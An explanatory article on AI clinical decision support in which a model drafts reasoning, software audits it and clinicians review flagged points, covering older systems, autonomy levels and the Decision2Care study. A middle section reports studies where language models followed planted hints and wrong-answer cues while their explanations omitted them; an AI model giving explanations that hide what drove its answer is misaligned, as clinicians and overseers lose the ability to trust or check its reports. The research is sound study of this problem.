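# Clinical decision support in which AI drafts and audits the reasoning and clinicians review the flagged uncertainties

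## The workflow and the older forms of decision support behind it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. More recently, developers have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to build systems that can read a patient's notes, propose diagnoses and give reasons in ordinary prose. These systems' mistakes read as fluently as their correct answers, so developers now put much effort into helping clinicians catch errors without redoing all the work.

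In one arrangement, the AI sets out its reasoning in a structured form, software first checks that reasoning, and the clinician concentrates on the points the software flags as doubtful. This arrangement has no standard name, and no single product defines it. Several groups have separately built systems of this kind, most of which carry out only some of the steps below.

### The sequence, step by step

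Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic with three days of cough and a sharp pain when she breathes in.

1. Patient data go in. The software takes the clinician's notes, the woman's own answers and the contents of her electronic medical record, the digital file that a clinic or hospital keeps on each patient, with past diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and allergies.
2. The AI writes a reasoning record: a structured account of the options it considered, the evidence for and against each, and its conclusion. At the centre is a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Here pneumonia comes first and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, comes second.
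3. A preliminary audit, which is an automated check, runs before the clinician reads anything. It might compare each statement with the patient's file, look for missing data or hold the conclusion against a guideline. In this case the reasoning record counts "no recent surgery" as evidence against a clot, but the file contains nothing about surgery either way.
4. The audit raises flags. A flag is a mark that asks the clinician to examine a particular case, claim or decision. One flag falls on the unsupported statement about surgery. Another falls on the clot, which is still a rival explanation, meaning a diagnosis other than the leading one that the evidence has not excluded.
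5. The clinician reviews and decides. She asks about surgery, learns of a knee operation two weeks earlier and orders a scan. If the AI had drafted that order, it would have waited for her sign-off: explicit approval, with or without edits, before advice reaches the patient or an order takes effect.
6. The system logs the reasoning record, the flags, the clinician's changes and, once somebody knows it, the true diagnosis. The hospital can then reconstruct a decision that went wrong, and count how often the flags pointed at real errors.

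The error in this invented case was easier to catch because it appeared in the text. If the AI had left the clot off its list, a check that only compared statements with the file would have passed all the remaining statements.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe something close to steps 3 to 6. In their design, the software checks a single patient encounter for missing data, inconsistencies and unreliable recommendations, and passes these to a clinician. They want the results logged and open to audit, and they want high-impact decisions to require explicit clinical approval. Their article is a viewpoint and does not report a trial of the design.

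The AI's reasoning needs an audit because of how a large language model works. The model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction. This procedure does not guarantee that a plausible sentence about a patient is true. The model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, compares this limit, the token window, to a rolling buffer in which the earliest parts of a text drop out once it exceeds the window, unless another component stores and recalls them. When a patient file is too long for the window, the designer has to choose what the model reads.

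### Rules and alerts

Each step of the workflow has a precedent. The five most important older arrangements, two of which involve only people, differ in how they divide the reasoning, the checking and the decision.

| Arrangement | Who thinks first | Who checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alert | The clinician, who writes an order or sets up a treatment | Software, against fixed rules | The clinician, who can usually override the alert |
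| Consulting program (the "Greek oracle") | Software | The clinician, who has only the program's answer to go on | The clinician |
| Critiquing system | The clinician, who proposes a plan | Software, which comments on the plan | The clinician |
| Second reader | Two clinicians, each on the same images | Each is a check on the other | The two together, or a third if they disagree |
| Supervised trainee | The trainee | A senior clinician | The senior clinician |

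Rule-based alerts are built from if-then rules. *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes an alarm system for breathing machines that researchers at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco built from such rules. One of its 23 alarms detects a leak around the tube in the patient's windpipe. The rule checks only whether the machine is ventilating the patient, whether the volume breathed out is less than three quarters of the volume breathed in, and whether the volume breathed out has fallen by more than 10% since the last measurement. If all three conditions are met, the program prints a message telling staff to check for a leak.

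That narrowness causes trouble as rules accumulate. Harrison's system, as Rennels and Miller call it, was a program for planning anaesthesia with about a thousand rules, most of which tied one clinical detail to one recommendation. Some of the recommendations contradicted each other, and the anaesthetist had to sort them out. Any system that raises flags can have the same problem, because software can produce a flag with very little computation but the clinician needs time to review it.

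Rules have the large advantage that people can read them. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, had a rule that round bacteria that grow in clumps and take up a particular stain are probably *Staphylococcus*, with a strength of 0.7. A user who asked why MYCIN had named *Staphylococcus* was shown that rule in English. This explanation was faithful, meaning that it reflected what had produced the answer. But MYCIN's researchers concluded that the rules did not contain enough of the strategy behind a diagnosis to explain it properly. Language models, by contrast, can give reasons that read well but are not faithful. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical language models, cites studies in which such reasons did not match the features that drove the prediction.

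### The Greek oracle

Other early programs were meant to do much more than raise an alarm. INTERNIST-1, which a team at the University of Pittsburgh began in the early 1970s, was designed to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010), Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, explains how the program stored its knowledge. Each disease had a profile of about 85 findings on average, and each finding had two scores. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, and the "frequency", from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis scored 0 for evoking strength and 4 for frequency, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but fever is too common in other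 conditions to suggest this one.

To use INTERNIST-1, a physician described the patient using a vocabulary of some 5,000 findings, typed them in and waited while the program analyzed the case. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. When the team tested the program on difficult published cases in 1982, it performed impressively but had trouble representing how symptoms change over time. It could record abdominal pain as acute or chronic, but not that the pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right side over several hours, as it often does in appendicitis.

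*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found few if any such programs in active use as consultants to physicians. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) attributed this partly to the ambition of the early designs, including their own. In the oracle model, the physician submits a question, receives a verdict and contributes nothing in between. Miller later added that most clinicians keep some diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case, so a program that starts from scratch wastes what they already know.

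In this explanation of their failure, the builders combine two separate complaints. The first is the labour of data entry, which alone might have been enough to make the program fail. Language models largely remove that labour because they can read notes as clinicians write them. The second is that the process has no place for the clinician's own thinking, and a faster program that still only delivers answers would not change that.

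The Pittsburgh team responded with Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which used the same knowledge base but answered in seconds to a few minutes. A physician could enter four findings (fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measure) and get 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. She could also enter her own diagnosis for QMR to test. QMR then listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the findings that it predicted but the patient lacked, and the findings that nobody had yet recorded and that would be good to check next. These lists cover much of what a reasoning record needs to contain for each diagnosis.

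### Programs that criticise a plan

Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale (not to be confused with Randolph Miller), built a program on that principle. His *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) presented ATTENDING, which reviewed an anaesthetist's plan for an operation. The anaesthetist chose the patient's details and the proposed drugs and techniques from menus. The program represented the possible choices as a network in which each complete path was one anaesthetic plan and each link had a list of risks. ATTENDING traced the anaesthetist's path, searched for other paths with fewer risks for that patient, and assembled a discussion in English.

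Rennels and Miller describe the case of a man with severe asthma who may also have lost blood volume. The physician proposes to anesthetize him with thiopental. ATTENDING's critique lists two risks, airway tightening from the asthma and a drop in blood pressure from the low blood volume. It suggests ketamine, which supports blood pressure and widens the airways, but leaves the choice to the physician.

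Perry Miller claimed that this approach had social, medical and medicolegal advantages over programs that in effect tell a doctor how to practise. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In 1983 ATTENDING was in experimental use for teaching anaesthesia residents. In 1988 Rennels and Miller wrote that none of the systems they surveyed was in operational clinical use.

They also asked how a sister program for ventilators should critique a plan when the physician is pursuing a different goal from the one the program assumes. An audit that compares a plan with a guideline has the same problem whenever a patient has declined the recommended treatment for reasons nobody recorded.

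A second difficulty was that doctors had to decide to consult the program. This was true of DxCON, which critiqued the choice of scans for patients with suspected blockage of the bile ducts. *Optimizing Radiologic Workup* (Swett, Rothschild and colleagues, 1989) shows its comments on a 74-year-old woman whose doctor had ordered a CT scan, found nothing remarkable and then asked for an ultrasound. According to the critique, the ultrasound should have come first and was unnecessary after a satisfactory CT. Swett and colleagues recognized that the program was useless to a physician who wrongly believed she already knew which test to order. They suggested that a future version could monitor test orders in the hospital's information system and show advice only when an order seemed to differ from the expected workup.

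That proposal combines two older forms of decision support, the critique and the alert. AI Consult, a language-model tool that audits clinicians' notes during live consultations, takes much the same approach.

### Second readers and trainees

Medicine also has older ways of checking work without software. In many breast-screening programmes two specialists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles any disagreement. The benefit depends on the two readers making different mistakes. If the second reader sees the first opinion before looking at the image, that opinion pulls their judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring, and the second reading is worth less than it appears.

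In a teaching hospital, a trainee interviews and examines the patient, writes a note and proposes a plan. A senior doctor reviews both, often sees the patient too, and countersigns. Systems such as g-AMIE put the AI in the trainee's place. g-AMIE, a Google research system, interviews patients and drafts an assessment for a physician to approve.

The comparison with supervising a trainee is helpful up to a point. Over months, a supervisor learns what a trainee tends to miss. She can ask why he ruled something out, and he can tell her what he saw at the bedside. A language model asked the same question generates new text, which may have little to do with how it arrived at its first answer. A senior doctor also countersigns the work of only a handful of trainees, while software can produce drafts faster than anyone can read them.

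### Levels of autonomy

Ye and colleagues sort medical AI into four levels by how much it may do without a person. At L0, the system only informs, for example by answering what an MRI is. At L1, it extracts and organises information, such as the medication list in a discharge note. At L2, decision support, it gives advice about one patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate. At L3, it acts under supervision, for example by gathering earlier results, drafting an order and placing it in a queue for sign-off.

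An L2 system produces text that the clinician has to turn into orders and messages, which adds work and can introduce copying errors. An L3 system prepares the order itself, but the order takes effect only after a clinician has reviewed it independently. Ye and colleagues expect that hospitals may later let such systems carry out low-risk, pre-approved steps alone, though the scale does not include this.

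Some products already work almost independently. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an opinion article that argues for AI as a teammate, cites ChestLink, European-certified software for screening chest X-rays. It credits ChestLink with a sensitivity of 99.9%, meaning it catches 999 of every 1,000 abnormal images. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, from a Harvard group, proposes grading systems by risk, with much weight on who must notice and respond when something goes wrong and whether anyone is ready to take over. Regulators classify decision support by their own criteria, which do not follow the research scales.

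The workflow sits at L2 when it delivers a reasoning record with flags, and at L3 when it also drafts orders or messages for sign-off. These labels apply only if a clinician still reads every case that the system does not flag. If clinicians open only the flagged cases and the rest go through, the software is acting independently on the rest, even if it is documented as L2 or L3. Even a required signature may not prevent this, since Ye and colleagues point to studies in which users of decision support accepted too much of what it suggested or grew tired of its alerts and ignored them.

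### Two directions of checking

In each design, either the AI drafts and the clinician checks, as with the oracle and the trainee, or the roles are reversed, as with the alert and the critique.

When the AI drafts, the clinician may save time, but she reads its opinion before forming her own, which exposes her to anchoring. She also has to notice what is missing from a document that looks complete. When the clinician drafts, she forms her own judgement first, but the AI saves her no thinking and gives her more to read. The AI can also work only from what she wrote down, so if she never asked about a knee operation, the AI has to detect that the question is missing.

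Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, and it includes treating the absence of a warning as reassurance. This is a risk whether the AI drafts the reasoning or audits the clinician's. A clinician who checks an AI's draft may skim the parts without flags. A clinician whose own note draws no comment may take that as agreement, although the audit may have missed a problem.

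A trial in one direction is therefore weak evidence about the other. Doctors who improve their notes after an AI audit may still miss errors in an AI's draft, because finding a fault in a finished argument is a different task from answering a question about their own reasoning.

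## How the AI's reasoning is recorded so that it can be checked

An automated audit can check only what the reasoning record contains, so a designer has to choose the form of the record before building the checks. The AI can write free text, it can fill in fixed fields, or it can answer set questions by giving each possible answer a probability. For the 58-year-old woman with a cough and a possible clot in the lung, the three records might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

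| Form | Entry about the clot | What software can check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "A clot is less likely because she has had no recent surgery." | Very little, until another program splits the text into separate claims |
| Fixed fields | Diagnosis: pulmonary embolism. For: pain on breathing in. Against: no recent surgery. Source in the file: blank. | Whether every field has an entry of the right type |
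| Log of choices | Main explanation: pneumonia 0.70, pulmonary embolism 0.20, other 0.10. Order a chest CT now? 0.35, so no order. | Whether the action followed from the probabilities, and how they change when the data change |

### Free text and fixed fields

Language models produce free text by default. When that text sets out reasoning step by step, researchers call it a chain of thought. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of language models for medical reasoning, defines it as a sequence of steps that accompanies a final answer. A clinician can read it like a colleague's note, and it can include things that no designer anticipated, such as a remark that two parts of the file contradict each other. The steps can also influence the answer, because the model usually generates them first and then predicts the answer from text that includes them, though the definition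 doesn't require the answer to depend on them.

The record is more orderly when the model must fill in fixed fields. *AeroSpectra Sentinel* (Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a research prototype that judges the severity of asthma attacks from breathing sounds and clinical signs. In five stages, a language model checks the quality of the recording, summarizes the evidence of wheezing, combines this with signs such as the oxygen level, looks for emergencies, and writes a structured report. Each stage receives the previous stage's output and must return an object that fits a schema, which is a list of required fields and the kind of entry each may hold. The third stage, for example, must return a ranked list of the factors driving the risk and an explanation of any conflict between the sounds and the clinical signs.

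That conflict matters in severe asthma, where airflow may be too weak to produce a wheeze. A free-text summary could present the absence of wheezing as reassuring and leave the conflict unaddressed. The prototype's fourth stage must record whether a danger sign overrides the sound analysis. Aueawatthanaphisut compared four versions of the language-model component on 40 simulated cases, and the version with both safety rules and a schema did best on safety and consistent documentation. Simulated cases are weak evidence for clinical use, and the comparison did not measure whether clinicians find more errors when the reasoning is recorded in fields rather than prose.

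A schema makes some omissions obvious, such as the blank source field in the table, but it can't be used to check whether a completed field is true. The model could fill the blank with a reference to a real note that contains nothing about surgery. Ye and colleagues describe audits in which medical language models made this kind of mistake with published literature, often citing papers that were only loosely relevant or did not fully support the claim.

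### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A record can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a triage nurse writes "possible clot?" in the notes. The AI reads this, ranks pulmonary embolism first among the possible diagnoses, and cites the patient's fast pulse and chest pain. Both findings are in the file, so they pass an audit against it. The clinician then believes she has a second opinion, when the AI may only have repeated the nurse's guess and added findings that support it.

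The record in this example is not faithful, because the findings it cites did not produce the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. The review calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning.

Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers usually test its explanations by planting a cue that could influence the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, which should have no bearing on the answer. Models followed such cues but did not mention them in their explanations. In 2025,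 Chen, Benton and colleagues used planted hints to test reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that these models did not always disclose the hints they used.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to medicine, giving 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. The position cue from 2023 had almost no effect. But when the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

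Afolabi and colleagues concede that a model trained to follow instructions may well accept an explicit hint. Researchers also disagree about whether a chain of thought that omits the hint is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper whose title includes the claim that "chain-of-thought can be faithful without hint verbalization". Every explanation leaves something out, and one that omits the hint could still include other reasons that mattered. But the omission still harms a clinician who wants an independent opinion, because clinical notes are full of hints, including her own suspicions, and she needs to know when the AI has repeated one.

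A second experiment by the same group used a prompt that required fixed fields. Each model had to return at most five reasoning steps, each with a reason and a word-for-word quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, so requiring exact quotations in a fixed format did not guarantee that the answer depended on the quoted evidence.

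The 10% figure is easy to overinterpret because, as Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge, removing one item at a time cannot detect reasons that jointly support a diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses meningitis from a fever, a stiff neck and cloudy spinal fluid would still diagnose it without the fever, even though the fever was part of her reasoning.

They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as a further sign of unfaithfulness. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment. The models had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so the correction rate is based on very few questions, and overall accuracy fell slightly after the removals.

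### Decision2Care: a log of choices

One response to unfaithful explanations is to stop asking the AI for them. The preprint *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system for emergency and intensive care that makes none of its decisions by generating text. A decision model supplies probabilities, and a controller turns them into actions using fixed rules.

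The decision model receives the current state of the case, s, and a question, q, which is one of two types. A Choice lists K named options, and the model returns a probability for each, p₁ to p_K, which add up to 1. A Noul is a yes/no question about whether a statement is true, and the model returns the probability that it is. Both names come from TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, the decision model used in most of the experiments. TypeSafe's chief executive announced Jev on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Models of this type answer all their questions in a single pass (*TypedBench*, 2026), which makes them much faster than a model that has to generate a paragraph.

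A diagnostic work-up with Decision2Care runs in rounds:

1. The controller asks which action to take next. The options are a physical examination, vital signs, laboratory tests, imaging, a review of home medication, or the final diagnosis. It carries out the most probable one.
2. Each action brings further questions. For the physical examination, the controller asks a yes/no question about every body system and retrieves the recorded findings for each one that scores at least 0.5. For laboratory tests, it has the model rank groups of tests and then asks whether each test in a group "should be ordered now". For imaging, the model chooses one scan or the option of no further imaging.
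3. The controller adds the findings to the state and starts the next round.
4. The rounds end when "final diagnosis" is the most probable action, when no other action remains, or after 30 actions.
5. The model then picks a diagnosis code from ICD-10-CM, the catalogue that US hospitals use. It works down from chapter to block to category to individual code. The controller multiplies the probabilities along each path and keeps several branches open, so that one poor choice near the top does not settle the result.

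Cases took an average of 233 questions. For each one, the software logs the wording, the state at that moment, the probabilities and the rule the controller applied. A reviewer can return to any point and ask the question again, or remove a test result and see whether the answer changes.

The log accurately shows how the probabilities led to the action, because the controller has nothing else to act on. However, it doesn't explain how the patient's data led to those probabilities. A reviewer can find out what lies behind a probability of 0.45, for example, only by changing the data and querying the AI again.

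### A clot after a gallbladder operation

The preprint's most detailed example is a patient who came to the emergency department with pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed. The patient had a pulmonary embolism, which doctors often miss. In this case, the site of the pain and the recent operation both suggested an abdominal cause.

Given only the history, the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism. Cholecystitis was impossible because the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The agent kept ordering tests, and the probability of pulmonary embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. The final code was for pulmonary embolism.

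A hospital reviewing this case could see when embolism became a serious possibility, which scan settled the diagnosis, and that the work-up began with acute cholecystitis as the leading diagnosis, which is absurd for a patient whose gallbladder had been removed two weeks earlier. The log does not record why. Bao and colleagues point out that the history named cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, so the model may simply have responded to the word. They could suggest this only because they read the history alongside the number in the log. If a language model had written "acute cholecystitis, two weeks after removal of the gallbladder", a clinician would have caught the contradiction at a glance.

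Bao and colleagues obtained these probabilities for the competing diseases after the work-up, by putting an extra question to the saved states. The agent did not use them, and the controller acted only on answers about what to do next and how to code the diagnosis. The probabilities are the most readable part of the record, but they need not match the decisions. Over all cases, the true disease ranked first in the differential 93.3% of the time at the end of the work-up, but the final code was correct only 86.5% of the time. Part of that gap may reflect the difference between picking from a short list of diseases and picking an exact code.

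Bao and colleagues also chose this case for its striking result. They looked for work-ups that started with a wrong disease at 0.5 or more and switched to the right one after a guideline-recommended test, then favoured those with the largest shifts and the longest, most varied sequences of tests. The results across all cases were less dramatic but still good. On the history alone, the true disease led in 71.4% of work-ups. Test results moved the leading disease from wrong to right in about 124 of 546 cases per run, and from right to wrong in about 4.

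### Accuracy against agents that write text

The 546 cases were past admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, each with one of 12 diseases, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a heart attack. The comparator was MIRA-v2, an agent that reasons and orders tests by writing text. Its developers adapted it from MIRA so that it could run on a hospital's own servers. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026) describes MIRA. Bao and colleagues ran MIRA-v2 with three language models.

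| System | Mean accuracy | Median time per case | Cost of one run of all 546 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care with Jev | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

Decision2Care's accuracy was at the bottom of the text-writing agents' range, though Bao and colleagues describe it as within that range. When a case counted as correct if at least three of five runs were right, Decision2Care did significantly worse than MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 5. More than half of the gap in mean accuracy came from cholecystitis, where Decision2Care's usual error was to code gallstones without inflammation. A different decision model in the same framework scored 87.8% on cholecystitis, compared with 77.7% for Jev, so the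 weakness seems to come more from Jev than from the format.

The very large speed advantage helps auditing because it lets a reviewer repeat a work-up many times with small changes. The 2.2 seconds do not include the time taken by the extra questions that produced the differential.

The two systems also received the history differently. Decision2Care got the recorded history directly, and in 164 of the 546 cases this included information about what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient, whose instructions limited what it could reveal about that. The difference probably favoured Decision2Care, though leaving out the histories with emergency department information did not lower its accuracy in the subset of cases where Bao and colleagues could check.

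A bigger limitation is that the study was retrospective, so the agent could retrieve only what doctors had ordered at the time. When it requested a CT scan, a report existed in 72% of cases, and for an MRI in 15%. It read the radiologist's report, not the images, so when the chest CT raised its estimate for the embolism from 0.45 to 0.96, a radiologist had already done much of the diagnostic work. Some diseases were also rare in the sample, with 15 cases of pulmonary embolism and only 7 of bleeding around the brain, of which the agent diagnosed 43% correctly.

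### What a list of options leaves out

A model that scores a list cannot invent a test that does not exist, which is an advantage over free text, but it also cannot propose anything missing from the list. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the share that belongs to a missing diagnosis goes to the listed ones, which can make a wrong answer look more likely than it is. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested Jev and similar models, points out that probabilities over listed options do not explicitly represent the chance that the right one is absent.

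Decision2Care has two defences against a diagnosis missing from its list. Its final code can come from anywhere in the catalogue, and its differential includes the option "other". The "other" option may be a weak defence. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed exam questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The accuracy of leading AI systems fell, in some cases by more than a third. Those systems were not decision models like Jev, but choosing "other" is much the same task. Decision2Care's own evaluation hardly tested this option, since every patient had one of the 12 diseases on the list.

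Bao and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose the options and the decision model could score them. This would help with unusual cases, but the list of options would depend on generated text, and a reviewer would have to check for options the language model had left out.

The probabilities also need careful reading, because 0.96 for an embolism does not mean that 96 of 100 such patients have one. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026), which covers the same type of model in telecommunications, notes that probabilities can add up to 1 and still be systematically too high or too low. In the rheumatology study, Jev's probabilities were too high on diagnostic cases, although that estimate rests on only 52 cases. Bao and colleagues tested whether diagnoses made with higher confidence were more often correct, but not whether the percentages matched how often they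 were correct.

Repeating a question does not always give the same result. When Bao and colleagues put identical treatment questions to Jev a second time, the probability shifted by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 decisions to treat (1.9%) crossed the 0.5 threshold. A reviewer who removes a test result and sees a borderline decision flip should therefore repeat the original question before attributing the change to the missing result.

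The main limitation is that a change in probability shows what moved the answer, but not whether it should have. The log entry would look the same whether a scan report raised the probability of a disease because the model weighed it properly against the rest of the file or because the model matched one phrase in the report.

Clinicians did read some of these logs, though for a different task. Three intensive-care doctors reviewed Decision2Care's predictions of death in 72 past cases, after making their own. They saw which records the agent had opened, the probabilities behind each step and the prediction, but not the patient's outcome. The median review took 1.2 minutes. The researchers deliberately included many failures, so the agent's prediction about death within 90 days was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases. The doctors still rated the prediction as at least defensible in 84% of their reviews.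 Death is hard to predict, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of the three doctors had been wrong too, so a defensible prediction could easily turn out false. But the high rating also means the doctors seldom found anything in the log that made them reject a prediction, even when it was wrong.

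## The preliminary audit: what is checked, and by what

The intensive-care doctors who read Decision2Care's logs had to find the weak points themselves, and they seldom rejected a wrong prediction. A preliminary audit does part of that search in advance. Software can check a draft in five main ways, and a system may combine several.

| Check | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
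| Claim matching | The draft's statements, plus the patient's file or a library of sources | Find the passage that bears on each statement and compare the two | A flag on each unsupported statement | Misses whatever the draft left out |
| Fixed rules | Coded facts, such as a drug, a dose and an allergy | Apply written if-then conditions | A flag or a blocked order | Gives a wrong result when a coded fact is wrong |
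| Critique by the same model | The draft and its reasoning | The model rereads its own work under a new instruction | Objections or a revised answer | Repeats the gap in knowledge that caused the error |
| Critique by a different model | The draft, with or without the file | A second model grades the draft | A verdict, often with reasons | Flags sound drafts and shares some of the first model's errors |
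| Evidence removal | The complete case | Delete one item and run the case again | The change in the answer | Shows what the answer depends on, but not whether it is right |

### Matching claims to the patient's file or a source

In the example of the 58-year-old woman with a cough, claim matching caught the statement "no recent surgery", which was absent from her file. The software splits a draft into statements, searches the file for passages relevant to each one, and labels it as supported, contradicted or absent. Many harmless statements are also absent, because clinicians leave a great deal out of their notes, so the designer has to decide which absences to flag.

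General medical claims need a published source. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a library of guidelines and studies, each labelled with its authors, date and strength of evidence. The model may build its answer only from passages retrieved from this library, and it attaches a reference to each point. This differs from products that write the answer first and add citations afterwards. The paper describes a design without a prototype and lists citation accuracy among the open problems.

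*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much seeing the patient's data helps an auditor. Ghafouri took correct runs by AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated record system, and planted errors of eight types to produce 416 faulty runs. Six language models then judged the faulty runs and, to measure false alarms, the correct originals. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Access to the clinical evidence made the judges significantly more reliable.

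The hardest errors to detect were clinical values that the agent had reported incorrectly. This is surprising, because checking a value only requires comparing two numbers. An ordinary program can do that exactly if the draft stores the value in its own field and identifies the entry it came from.

### Fixed rules for allergies, doses and guidelines

Before issuing its drug orders, Decision2Care checks them for allergies, doses too high for the patient's kidneys, bleeding risks and duplication of drugs the patient already takes. Bao and colleagues describe a patient with appendicitis who was allergic to cefaclor, a cephalosporin antibiotic. The agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, and the check flagged ceftriaxone, another cephalosporin. Its second choice included cefazolin, also a cephalosporin, and the check flagged that too. The third choice, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin,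 passed. The controller allows two rounds of replacement, so this was the last combination the agent could have tried.

The check apparently relies on the decision model's scores, although it looks like a lookup in a table of drug families. The model scores each possible concern, and the controller raises a flag for any score of 0.50 or more. So the same model that chose ceftriaxone also scored it as unsafe, and only the threshold is a fixed rule. A reviewer can see both flags in the log but would need other knowledge to decide whether the risk of a reaction was real.

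The asthma prototype AeroSpectra Sentinel uses the older kind of rules, written by hand. Aueawatthanaphisut set the weights of its risk score and listed the danger signs that override the sound analysis, such as very low oxygen, confusion or an inability to speak. The overrides are needed because the best sound classifier missed 6 of the 30 asthma recordings in its test set.

Guidelines are harder to check than allergies because they contain long chains of conditions. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can follow such a chain when it has the text and reasons through it step by step. The task was to decide which of nine treatment scenarios in the guidelines applied to a patient with lung cancer. The language model and a conventional program received identical facts about each patient, including the correct cancer stage, so any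 difference in their answers came from how they applied the guidelines.

The program chose the right scenario in 79.9% of cases. The language model chose correctly in 38.3% when it had only a list of the scenarios, and in 59.5% when it also had the guideline's entry rules word for word. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 58.3%. Adding nine worked examples reduced this to 35.4%, and taking the most common of five answers hardly helped. The extra reasoning did raise the share of cases in which the model found the right broad group of scenarios from 75.2% to 94.2%, the same as the program. But the model then often took the wrong branch within the group, especially for patients whose cancer had spread.

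The study used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model might do better. A program also extracted the correct answers from clinicians' treatment plans by keyword search, and no independent panel reviewed those answers. On a multiple-choice test covering 53 decision trees, the rule-based system beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point, but it needed only about two language model calls per case, compared with roughly 20 for systems in which several AI agents discuss the case.

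Rules also depend on the accuracy of the facts they are given. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the program unchanged but varied its input. The program matched the clinicians' scenario in 67.0% of cases when a language model filled in set fields and rules calculated the cancer stage, but in 24.7% when the input was a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. A rule that checks a dose against kidney function can likewise give the wrong answer if a language model has copied the kidney result from the wrong date.

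The rules can also contain mistakes. Lu and colleagues had AI coding assistants draft their rules, then tested the code and reviewed it by hand. That review takes a lot of work, but a hospital has to do it only once for each version of a guideline, while a language model's reasoning needs checking for every patient.

### A model that rereads its own draft

Self-critique is the easiest check to build because it needs only a second prompt. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) describes a typical version. The model first answers a question and explains its reasoning. The second prompt includes the question, answer and reasoning, with an instruction to verify them as a critical reviewer.

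The study tested self-critique with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, self-critique raised accuracy by 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. On PubMedQA, which asks about findings in research abstracts, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 and 2.0 points. Changes this small could be partly noise, but they give little reason to rely on a model to check its own answers.

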